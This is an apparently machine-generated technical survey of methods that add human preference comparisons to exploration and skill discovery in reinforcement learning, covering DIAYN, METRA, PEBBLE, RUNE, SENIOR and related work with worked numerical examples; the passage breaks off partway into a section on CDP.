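# Adding human preference feedback to exploration during reinforcement learning

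## Exploration rewards and rewards learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Normally an engineer writes the scoring rule in advance, for one task. Two lines of research try to do without such a rule. In one, the agent is scored for exploring, with no task, and learns varied behaviours. In the other, people watch pairs of short clips of the agent and pick the better one, and a second program learns a scoring rule from their choices. Since about 2021, several groups have combined the two by collecting people's judgements while the agent is still exploring.

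An agent rewarded only for exploring can learn behavior that people don't want, which is a reason to add human preference feedback. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated "cheetah" with METRA, an exploration method that rewards an agent for moving in many different ways. The cheetah learned to cover ground in both directions, often by rolling. It rolled over more than half of the time when its input was a list of joint angles and similar measurements, and it flipped in more than 70% of episodes when its input was camera images. Such motion could damage a real robot. The researchers also declared part of the ground hazardous for a simulated four-legged robot. The agent trained with METRA went there as readily as anywhere else, because the hazard existed only in the researchers' description and the reward had no term for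 hazards or damage.

### Reward with no task

The usual formal description, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) give in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the state, s: the agent's situation at one moment, such as the positions and angles of a robot's limbs. An action, a, is what the agent does next. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is the part that training changes. The reward, r, is the number the agent receives for one step. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

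r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Most rewards are extrinsic, meaning they measure progress on a task someone has chosen. An intrinsic reward does not depend on a chosen task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) defines it as a reward computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. Many quantities can serve as intrinsic rewards, including the error in the agent's predictions of the next state, how rarely it has visited a state, and how much its actions influence what happens next. When a task reward also exists, researchers commonly add the two with weights, r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext, where λ is between 0 and 1. Much of the work on human feedback during exploration keeps this sum but replaces the task reward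 with a reward learned from people.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

A novelty reward trains a policy to keep seeking new experiences. Unsupervised skill discovery instead trains a policy to perform a range of behaviours, called skills. The policy, π(a|s, z), receives an extra input, z, which stays fixed for a whole episode and determines which skill it performs. The difficulty is finding an intrinsic reward that makes the skills differ.

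Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed the method known as DIAYN, which uses mutual information between states and skills:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is an observer's uncertainty about which skill is running before seeing anything, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty left after seeing one state. Their difference is large when a glance at the robot gives the skill away. DIAYN draws z uniformly, which holds H(Z) at its maximum, so only H(Z|S) remains to be reduced. A second neural network, the discriminator q(z|s), learns to guess the skill from the state, and the agent's reward for a step is

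r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. Suppose there are four skills, so that p(z) = 0.25. If the discriminator can do no better than chance, q is also 0.25 and the reward is 0. If it puts 0.9 on the right skill the reward is 1.28, and if it is certain the reward is 1.39, the most that four skills allow. The full objective also makes each skill act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, on the reasoning that a jittery skill must keep well away from the others if nobody is to confuse them.

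With no task reward, the cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips, and fall over. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference between states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They used random actions to address this problem.

The remedy worked poorly in later experiments. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran DIAYN with continuous values of z on the Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, and it learned a set of poses, standing in place with its legs at different angles. The original DIAYN experiments, which used a fixed list of separate skills, did produce jumping and curved walking on the Ant, so the outcome depends on the set-up. Park, Choi and colleagues explain that mutual information does not change when the states are stretched or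 shrunk, so a difference of two degrees at one joint can satisfy the objective as fully as a difference of twenty metres across the floor. Infinitely many solutions are equally good, and training settles on the easiest, which is usually to stand still and pose. In the example with four skills, a robot that has taken up its pose receives a reward of 1.39 at every step for holding it.

### Rewarding distance

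Park and colleagues changed the objective so that the agent has to travel. Their method, LSD, uses a learned function φ that maps each state to a point in the same space as z. If z has two coordinates, φ(s) is a point on a plane and z is an arrow on it. Write Δ for the displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) between the first and last states of an episode. One version of the mutual-information objective asks that Δ be equal to z, and so minimises the squared gap between them. Multiplying out gives

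−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² + (a term that is constant on average)

The first term is high when the displacement points along z. The second penalises long displacements. LSD keeps the first and drops the second.

By itself Δ·z could grow without end if φ merely produced larger numbers, so LSD adds a limit: φ may not place two states further apart than they really are, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. With that limit in force, the agent can raise the objective beyond a certain point only by changing its state a great deal. The total displacement is the sum of the displacements at each step, which yields a reward that the agent can receive as it goes along:

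r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

Here s′ is the state that follows s.

LSD measures the distance between states as the straight-line distance between their coordinates. This works for joint angles and positions but means little for camera images, where the size of the change in pixels need not match how far the robot has moved. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Neighbouring states are one step apart, so the limit becomes ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1, and the reward formula is unchanged. *METRA* derives its objective from the Wasserstein dependency measure, which is related to mutual information. This measure grows with the distance between the states that different skills reach, whereas mutual information reflects only that the states differ. The derivation also requires the values of z to average to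 zero, because otherwise one direction would be rewarded under most skills and the skills would drift the same way.

Suppose z = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the robot moves from φ(s) = (2.0, 1.0) to φ(s′) = (2.8, 1.6). The movement is (0.8, 0.6), whose length is 1, the most the limit allows. The reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A movement exactly along z would have earned 1.0. Under the opposite skill, z = (−0.6, −0.8), the same step earns −0.96. If the robot steps back to where it was, it loses the 0.96 it gained, so rocking back and forth earns no net reward. Unlike in DIAYN, the robot earns nothing more by holding a pose, so a pose that takes three steps to reach can earn it at most 3 in the whole episode, while moving along z for 200 steps can earn it up to 200.

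In training, the agent draws a z, runs an episode with it and stores the result. The program then adjusts φ to increase the product above, with a penalty that enforces the limit, and adjusts the policy to collect more of the reward. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments, and it was the only one that learned varied locomotion for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone. Methods that reward only novelty did poorly even on the Ant, whose state is 29 numbers, because the agent can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. One limitation of METRA is that its simplified objective favours behaviours that move in a straight line through the space of φ. Another is that it was tested only on locomotion and manipulation.

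The formula also accounts for the rolling cheetah. It contains φ, z and a limit on step length, but no term for posture. If rolling carries the robot as far per step as running does, it earns the same reward.

### Exploring a lot and finding out little

Besides safety, a more basic complaint against intrinsic rewards is that an agent can maximise one perfectly and still miss what there was to learn. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett use a small invented machine to prove this for several common intrinsic rewards in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (October 2026).

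The machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. Play keeps the display lit, and it shows digits and colours in response to button presses, following a random rule the agent already knows. In both modes the agent hears the alarm if it rings. Inspection is more informative in an exact sense. Because the display's rule is known, one can accurately simulate a playing agent's record from an inspecting agent's record. The reverse is impossible because silence so far never rules out a later alarm.

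One exploration reward is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen an observation, so less familiar observations give more reward. An agent that inspects sees a dark display forever and gets little reward. For any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips inspection. Rewarding surprising observations has the same result, because fair random digits stay surprising. So does rewarding empowerment, the agent's influence over what comes next, because the buttons work only in play. DIAYN fails in a separate five-state example, where its best solutions discover the one unknown fact at most half of the time.

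Some rewards pass the test. Information gain, which rewards the agent for changes in its beliefs about which world it is in, leads to inspection whenever later rewards are discounted. The researchers also prove that its undiscounted total rises with every strict improvement in exploration, provided that there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability.

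Viteri and colleagues show that an agent can earn a high intrinsic reward without exploring usefully, but they don't estimate how often this happens in practice. The environments were built to bring out the failures, and the proofs concern perfect maximisers, which real training rarely produces. The work also leaves out LSD and METRA.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can supply what the intrinsic reward lacks, but they cannot score every step of a run that lasts hundreds of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made it practical to train deep neural networks with human feedback. Earlier systems, which they credit, also learned from preferences, but only on small problems with hand-coded features. Later work on preferences in reinforcement learning largely uses the 2017 formulation.

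Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the current estimate of the reward. The program cuts pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare. A neural network r̂ (the reward model) trains on all the comparisons so far, and its output is the preference reward. The person compares clips instead of scoring them because Christiano and colleagues found that people's comparisons are more consistent than their scores.

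To learn from a choice, the model must turn rewards into a prediction of what the labeller will choose. Let R₁ be the sum of r̂ over the steps of the first segment and R₂ the sum over the second. Then

P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the cross-entropy between prediction and choice:

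loss = −[μ₁ log P(first preferred) + μ₂ log P(second preferred)]

with μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the labeller chose the first segment, the other way round for the second, and one half each for a tie.

If the sums are 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first segment is 0.73. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the labeller had chosen the second, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two sums towards each other and eventually made the second larger. Christiano's team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and limits the harm from a single careless answer.

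With 700 human comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. In less than an hour, the team used 900 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, most of the agents improved a good deal, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. Each curve for human labellers shows a single run, so small differences among them mean little. For other tests, the team used a simulated labeller, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on the Ant, where people did better because they were told to favour a robot that stood upright.

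In one control experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent performed poorly because it soon reached situations unlike any in the early clips, and the reward model had no comparisons from such situations to learn from. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. An agent with an intrinsic reward deliberately seeks new situations, so early comparisons would probably become outdated at least as fast, though this experiment did not test that.

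### What the comparisons leave open

A preference reward assigns a number to each step, but part of that number is arbitrary. Adding 5 to r̂ at every step raises the sums over two 50-step segments by 250 each, which leaves their difference, and therefore every predicted choice, unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general result that a Bradley–Terry score, where one exists, is unique up to an additive constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

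A score that fits people's preferences exists only if the log odds of their preferring A to B, B to C and C to A sum to zero. They may not if labellers attend to speed in one pair and posture in the next, but training still produces a reward model. The model will also pick up labellers' habits. If inattentive labellers tend to choose whatever looks familiar, familiarity can become part of the reward. An agent that is "aligned" in the sense used in this literature therefore agrees with its labellers' choices, which may be careless.

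Doubling every reward changes the predictions. Sums of 2.0 and 1.0 give a probability of 0.73 that the labeller prefers the first clip, while sums of 4.0 and 2.0 give 0.88. The labeller's inconsistency therefore fixes the scale, because someone who prefers the first clip 73% of the time implies a gap of 1.0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisy comparisons carry information about the size of rewards and that noiseless ones reveal only their order. But the gap of 1.0 is measured relative to an assumed level of noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one, partly by assuming that the scale of the noise is 1. If a simulated labeller never errs, its comparisons no longer fix the scale. A gap of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.31, a gap of 2.0 gives 0.13,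 and a gap of 10 gives almost none, so the rewards can keep growing until regularisation or the end of training stops them.

None of this matters much while the preference reward is the only reward, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. It matters as soon as a second reward joins it. Take the sum that Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, use in their method HaSD:

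r = α · r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The trade-off weight α sets how much the labeller's preferences count. If z has length 1, the limit on φ keeps the size of the second term at each step within the distance between the two states. HaSD allows any measure of distance here, and its experiments build on LSD, which uses the straight-line distance. With METRA's temporal distance, the term would lie between −1 and 1 at each step. The preference reward has no comparable cap. In a segment of 50 steps, the gap of 1.0 from the worked example is an average of 0.02 per step. With α = 1 and METRA's limit, a clear preference would therefore have little effect beside a reward for travelling of up to 1 per step. If the reward model's outputs then grew tenfold during training, the effect would be the same as raising α from 1 to 10, even though α itself had not changed.

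The constant can also do harm, though not in episodes of fixed length, where it adds the same amount to every policy's return. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a positive constant rewards the robot for staying up, and a negative one rewards it for falling early. If a method multiplies the two rewards, shifting one changes how strongly the other counts.

The usual fix is to standardise the learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled them to a mean of zero and a constant spread, noting that the comparisons leave their position underdetermined. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, standardises Bradley–Terry scores within each task, then squeezes them into a fixed range before using them as an auxiliary reward. Standardising makes a given α mean roughly the same thing from one run to the next. Whoever trains the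 agent must still choose α, because the comparisons do not determine it.

### Filtering afterwards

Post-hoc filtering avoids mixing the rewards. The agent explores on intrinsic reward alone, and people then review the finished behaviours and keep only those they accept. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that judgements collected during training achieve something that the same number used for filtering at the end would not, because an agent guided from early on wastes less effort on skills nobody wants. With filtering, if most of the cheetah's ways of covering ground involve rolling, people can discard those, but they cannot pick a clean run that the robot never learned.

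## Exploring to make comparisons informative: PEBBLE, RUNE and SENIOR

Exploration matters even when people want an agent to learn one behaviour, such as walking or opening a door, rather than a repertoire of skills. The reward model can learn only from clips that the agent produces. An agent that explores well gives the labeller more informative clips to compare, so the labeller may need to compare fewer of them.

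### A better first batch of clips

At the start of training, the agent acts at random. A simulated four-legged robot, for example, twitches and falls over, and its clips look much alike, so the labeller calls a pair equal or picks one arbitrarily. A tie trains the reward model to give both clips the same total reward, which it probably almost did already, and neither clip shows any walking to learn from. Most of these early comparisons teach the reward model little, so the agent needs many of them before it improves.

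Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, had the agent explore before anyone labelled anything. For its first 10,000 steps the agent trains on an intrinsic reward alone. The reward approximates state entropy, H(s) = −E[log p(s)], where p(s) is the density of the agent's visits around state s. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its visits over many different states. Estimating p(s) is hard for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements, so PEBBLE uses a distance instead:

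r_int(s) = log ‖s − s_k‖

Here s_k is the k-th nearest state to s among all those in the agent's stored experience. If that neighbour is 2.0 away, the reward is 0.69, and if it is 0.1 away, the reward is −2.30. As the agent keeps returning to a region, its stored states crowd together there and the reward falls, which pushes it elsewhere. Novelty rewards of this kind can leave a robot contorting itself on the spot, as the tests of METRA showed. That matters less here, because the pre-training only has to produce clips that differ enough for a labeller to prefer one. (HaSD also begins with an unguided phase.)

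After pre-training, the agent trains on the preference reward and pauses regularly for labelling. In the locomotion experiments, it paused every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that train on fresh experience and then discard it, because the reward kept changing as comparisons came in. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step and trains on it many times. Each step is stored with its reward, which becomes outdated when the reward model changes. Suppose an early model gave 0.7 to a step in which the robot lunged forward, and after more comparisons the model gives the same step −0.2. An agent that trained on the stored 0.7 would keep learning to lunge. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model. This also lets the agent train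 on its pre-training experience, which it collected before any preference reward existed.

With a simulated labeller and a feedback budget of 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues also re-implemented the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, PPO, but even with up to 2,100 comparisons it did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Much of PEBBLE's advantage could come from reusing experience, so two other tests are better evidence about exploration. In the first, on the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance a lot, and pre-training improved it further. In the second, adding the same pre-training to the re-implemented 2017 method improved it on the four-legged robot and on a two-legged walker. Lee and colleagues claim no such improvement for the cheetah.

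Robot-arm tasks needed far more labels. Budgets ranged from 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated arm performs tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons. At 900 comparisons an hour, roughly the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment, one person would need about 56 hours to make 50,000.

The researchers also acted as labellers, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They used another 200 to teach the walker to use both legs. When trained on the benchmark's own reward, it had earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, but the reduction is hard to judge from these demonstrations because the results were shown in videos and the labellers had designed the algorithm.

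### Going where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE's dedicated exploration ends with the pre-training. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus that continues while the agent learns the task. Their method, RUNE, takes advantage of the fact that PEBBLE already trains three reward models on the same comparisons, each from different random starting weights. Where the comparisons are plentiful, the three models tend to give similar rewards. Where they are scarce, the predictions depend more on the starting weights, so they differ. RUNE treats that disagreement as a sign that the labeller's view of a state is unknown:

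r = mean(r̂₁, r̂₂, r̂₃) + β_t · std(r̂₁, r̂₂, r̂₃)

β_t = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ

The mean of the models' predictions is the preference reward, and their standard deviation is the exploration reward. Suppose the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step. The mean is 0.5, and the predictions differ from it by −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The average squared difference is 0.06, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.24. The exploration reward's weight, β_t, starts at 0.05, so the agent first receives 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.512. If all three models had predicted 0.5, it would have received 0.500.

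The agent can collect a bonus of 0.012 at every step, which adds up to 0.6 over a 50-step segment. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 73% preference for one segment over another corresponds to a gap of 1.0 between their summed rewards, so the bonus can sway the agent where preferences are mild. The bonus's weight also decays during training. Liang and colleagues tried three values of the decay rate ρ. The weight halves about every 6,900 steps with the middle value, 0.0001, and about every 69,000 steps with the slowest.

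The RUNE experiments used Meta-World and a simulated labeller that made no errors. The table gives final success rates, averaged over five runs, for the six tasks on which RUNE was added to PEBBLE.

| Task | Full budget (comparisons) | PEBBLE, full budget | PEBBLE, half budget | PEBBLE with RUNE, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
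| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Door Open | 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Door Close | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Window Close | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

On every task, RUNE did at least as well with half the comparisons as PEBBLE did with all of them. Scores were lower on a seventh task, Button Press, where RUNE was added to the PPO version of the 2017 method instead of PEBBLE. That method scored 0.51 with RUNE and 10,000 comparisons, and 0.46 with 20,000 comparisons but without RUNE.

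However, five runs is a small sample. PEBBLE's 0.80 on Door Close has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Some of the gains in the table may reflect a different outcome in only one of the five runs.

Liang and colleagues also tried three bonuses that don't use the preference labels: state entropy, the error in predicting the next state, and disagreement among several models of how the environment behaves. All three made PEBBLE learn faster, but RUNE helped more. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from exploring for longer, regardless of what the bonus measures.

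### Using the labels to choose where to explore

The reward models may disagree about a state that has nothing to do with the task. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) plots where a simulated arm went while it learned to lock a door. Under RUNE, the arm showed no particular tendency to explore around the lock, whereas under the paper's own method, SENIOR, it was concentrating on that area by 200,000 steps.

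SENIOR's bonus compares two densities. One, f_P(p), measures how densely the gripper's positions in the preference data cluster around position p. The other, f_E(p), measures how densely the agent's own visits cluster there. The bonus depends on their ratio:

g(p) = f_P(p) / f_E(p)

Suppose a position near the lock has a preference density of 0.6 and a visit density of 0.2, so g = 3. A position near the arm's starting point has 0.6 for both, so g = 1. The program rescales the ratios so that the lowest in a buffer of sampled experience becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the ratios range from 0.5 to 3, the lock position gets a bonus of 1 and the starting position gets 0.2. The program then multiplies the bonus by a weight that starts at 0.1 and decays as in RUNE, and adds the result to the preference reward.

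The other half of SENIOR chooses which pairs to show the labeller. Many methods pick pairs that the reward models are unsure about. Ni and colleagues object that people will find such a pair hard to judge, because it may show an arm that barely moves or two nearly identical motions. SENIOR draws random pairs, keeps those in which the gripper moves around most, and from these picks the pairs whose main directions of motion differ most. It finds each main direction by principal component analysis, which identifies the line the gripper moved along but not which way it went. The rule can therefore separate a sideways motion from an upward one more reliably than a push from a pull.

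Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks, with 250 comparisons for four of them and 1,000 for the other two. Adding it to PEBBLE raised average final success from 53% to 86%. Adding it to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN) raised the average from 54% to 97%. MRN also tunes the reward model by how well the agent's value estimates fit the preference data. On the door-locking task, MRN with SENIOR reached nearly 100% with 250 comparisons, where the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Each of SENIOR's two parts improved on MRN when added alone, and adding both gave the best results.

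RUNE did less well in this comparison than in its own paper. It averaged 60%, against PEBBLE's 53%. It beat PEBBLE on three tasks, matched it on one and did worse on two, including door locking, where it reached 54% and PEBBLE reached 82%. Most of the budgets were much smaller than those in the RUNE paper, and the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a competing method.

The team also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm, choosing the best run of each method and giving it 20 attempts per task. SENIOR with MRN opened a door in 85% of attempts and closed a box in 60%, compared with 50% and 10% for PEBBLE.

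Methods other than exploration can also reduce the need for human labels. According to Ni and colleagues, SURF (2022) generates additional labels from unlabelled segments and data augmentation (training on altered copies of existing data).

### What a simulated labeller leaves out

SENIOR chooses its pairs on the grounds that people find them easier to compare, but its experiments used a simulated labeller, for which every pair was equally easy. The gain must have come from something else, perhaps the greater variety of movement in the clips.

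Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark to make simulated labellers less perfect. It starts from a labeller that never errs and changes one thing at a time:

- A noisy labeller chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often picks the worse of two similar segments.
- A mistaken labeller reverses 10% of its answers, however obvious the pair.
- A short-sighted labeller gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next one. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps then carry about two-thirds of the total weight.
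- A labeller that can skip discards a pair if neither segment reaches a minimum reward.
- A labeller that can declare ties does so when the total rewards of the two segments are close.

The researchers ran PEBBLE and the PPO version of the 2017 method on two locomotion and two robot-arm tasks. Both often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken labellers. Skips and ties did not cause this problem, and on the four-legged robot they were more useful than perfect answers. Ni and colleagues later found that their selection rule also performed much worse when 10% of the answers were wrong. These results suggest that a feedback budget measured with a perfect labeller is a best case.

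Lee and colleagues also compared rules for choosing pairs, and their results complicate the case for SENIOR. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs for which the reward models' predictions were uncertain worked better than choosing at random, even though the labeller called more of those pairs ties. A program can recognise a tie exactly, but a person who sees two similar clips may guess, so the rule that works best with a program might work poorly with people.

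All five variants still derive their answers from the true reward. The mistakes in B-Pref are random, so they tend to cancel out over enough comparisons. A person who cares about something the reward omits will repeatedly disagree with it in the same direction, and more comparisons will not remove that difference. The variants also leave out fatigue, changes of mind during a long session, and disagreements between labellers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps no single variant matches real people, and suggest combining several.

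Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, give an idea of how large the difference can be. They trained a small drone to fly consecutive powerloops (vertical loops). One person judged 1,064 pairs of clips and gave a usable answer for 1,000 of them. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person had earlier written a reward function for the manoeuvre. Leaving ties aside, that function matched the person's choices only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. A simulated labeller built from it would have given the opposite answer on nearly two pairs in five, far more than B-Pref's 10%.

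Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to qualities such as smoothness and timing, which people notice and the formula does not capture. But only one person labelled the clips, so some of the disagreement could instead come from inconsistent labelling. They add that a person watching a clip cannot see how fast the drone's body is rotating or how much energy it uses, and that judgements depend on the camera angle. The labels were still good enough to train a policy that flew powerloops on a real 220-gram drone. The team also taught the drone to fly a vertical figure-eight, for which they had no reward function.

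### The cost of exploring what nobody has judged

A bonus for disagreement is the same whether the state is probably good or probably bad. Predictions of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.2 have the same standard deviation as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so RUNE adds 0.012 to both. This is partly intended, because the reward models cannot learn that a hazard is bad until the labeller has compared a clip that contains it. After that, their predictions should agree and the bonus should shrink, but the agent has already been in the hazard. In a simulator the visit only takes up training time, whereas a real robot could be destroyed.

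RUNE's small weight on the bonus limits the attraction. Its reward models produce values between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three predictions can't exceed 0.94 and the bonus can't exceed 0.047 per step. The bonus therefore can't reverse the order of two states whose average predictions differ by more than 0.047. The average itself may be a larger risk. Where there are no comparisons, the average is a guess, and a guess that is too high will attract the agent with or without a bonus. The three models may also agree on a wrong value, and the bonus is then low where a comparison would be most useful.

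Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, make it possible to see how much uncertainty about the reward contributes beside other kinds of uncertainty. Their agent learns a model of how the environment behaves and uses it to plan. At each step it imagines several hundred sequences of actions, refines the best ones, carries out the first action of the resulting plan and then plans again. The score of a plan H steps long is

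Σ γᵗ(r̂ + λ_r·u_r + λ_d·u_d) + γᴴ(q + λ_q·u_q)

The sum runs over the steps of the plan, r̂ is the average preference reward, and q is the expected return after the plan ends. The three u terms are the uncertainties about the reward, the environment's dynamics and q, and the program adjusts their weights λ automatically. When choosing pairs to label, UBP2 also favours those with both a high predicted preference and disagreement among the reward models. When the feedback budget runs out, planning stops and an ordinary policy takes over.

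On ten Meta-World tasks, with budgets of 500 to 10,000 simulated comparisons, UBP2 averaged 76.1% success over all of training, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. The same planner without either the uncertainty terms or the rule for choosing pairs averaged 62.6%, so planning alone accounts for little of the lead over RUNE. Nabail and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, UBP2's total shortfall against the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof relies on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, which the neural networks in the experiments may not provide.

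The researchers then removed one component at a time, with five runs per task:

| Version of UBP2 | Average success over training |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.1% |
| Without uncertainty about the reward | 75.5% |
| Without uncertainty about the value q | 74.3% |
| Without uncertainty about the dynamics | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |

Uncertainty about the reward, which RUNE relies on, made the least difference. Among versions that lacked one of the other two uncertainty terms, adding reward uncertainty raised the average from 70.8% to 74.3% in one case and lowered it from 72.5% to 69.8% in the other. An agent that already seeks out unfamiliar dynamics seems to gain little from also seeking states whose reward is uncertain.

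Nabail and colleagues also tried using uncertainty as a warning during evaluation, by reversing the sign of the bonuses so that the planner avoided uncertain plans. Success rates fell on all four tasks they report, for example from 77.7% to 30.8% on Drawer Open and from 36.4% to 6.4% on Sweep Into. They speculate that the uncertainty is useful for exploring but not a reliable sign of risk. If so, turning the bonus into a penalty would not by itself keep an agent out of harmful states.

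In the drone experiments, a disagreement bonus appeared to do harm. Merk and colleagues' method, REC, makes three changes to the PPO version of the 2017 method. First, it treats each clip's total reward as a bell curve whose width reflects the disagreement among five reward models. With average totals of 2.0 and 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for each, the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip is 0.99. With standard deviations of 1.0 it drops to 0.76, so greater disagreement makes the prediction less certain. Second, REC adds a random, always positive bonus that averages 0.8 times the disagreement, whereas RUNE's starting weight is 0.05. REC's training holds the average disagreement near 0.05, so a typical bonus is about 0.04, but the formula does not reduce the weight over time. Third, before each retraining, the program tests the five models on the newest comparisons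 and restarts the worst one from random weights.

Merk and colleagues added these changes one after another, using 1,000 simulated comparisons and three runs. On powerloops, the base method scored 238.9, and the first change raised the score to 281.0. Adding the bonus lowered it to 153.9, but then restarting the worst model raised it to 382.4, close to the 432.4 of an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward. On a simulated walker, however, the bonus raised the score from 777.5 to 829.4.

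The researchers credit the bonus with one of the largest gains on both tasks, but the powerloop scores do not support this. Those scores vary widely between runs, and the score of 153.9 has a standard deviation of 174.2. The researchers also did not test restarting without the bonus, so it is unclear whether the bonus helps the drone at all. A plausible explanation is that a badly fitted reward model creates disagreement where there is nothing useful to learn, and the bonus then sends the agent there.

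All of these experiments measure task success or reward, not how often the agent entered states that a labeller would reject. SENIOR's bonus should reduce such visits, because it directs the agent towards positions that are already common in the preference data. But this also limits what the agent can discover, since a position far from any in the compared clips has a preference density near zero and receives almost no bonus, even if the labeller would have liked it.

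## Restricting diversity to preferred regions: CDP

PEBBLE, RUNE and SENIOR use comparisons to teach an agent one behaviour, but comparisons can also shape a whole set of skills. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) is an early attempt to do this while the agent is still learning, whereas an earlier method, SkiP, extracts skills from recorded data. The paper's method, CDP, uses comparisons to find the states that people like, then has the agent spread its skills over those states only. It builds on two earlier methods, one for discovering skills in stages and one for exploring towards a target.

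### Explore, discover, learn

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) found in *Explore, Discover and Learn* that skill discovery methods like DIAYN often reach few states because they reward an agent for staying in familiar ones. With N skills, the agent can earn up to log N per step in a state that only one skill visits, but nothing in a state that no skill has visited, where the discriminator's predictions are no better than chance. In a maze whose rooms were joined by narrow gaps, most skills stayed in the first room, and training had not taken them beyond the states that an untrained, random policy already visited.

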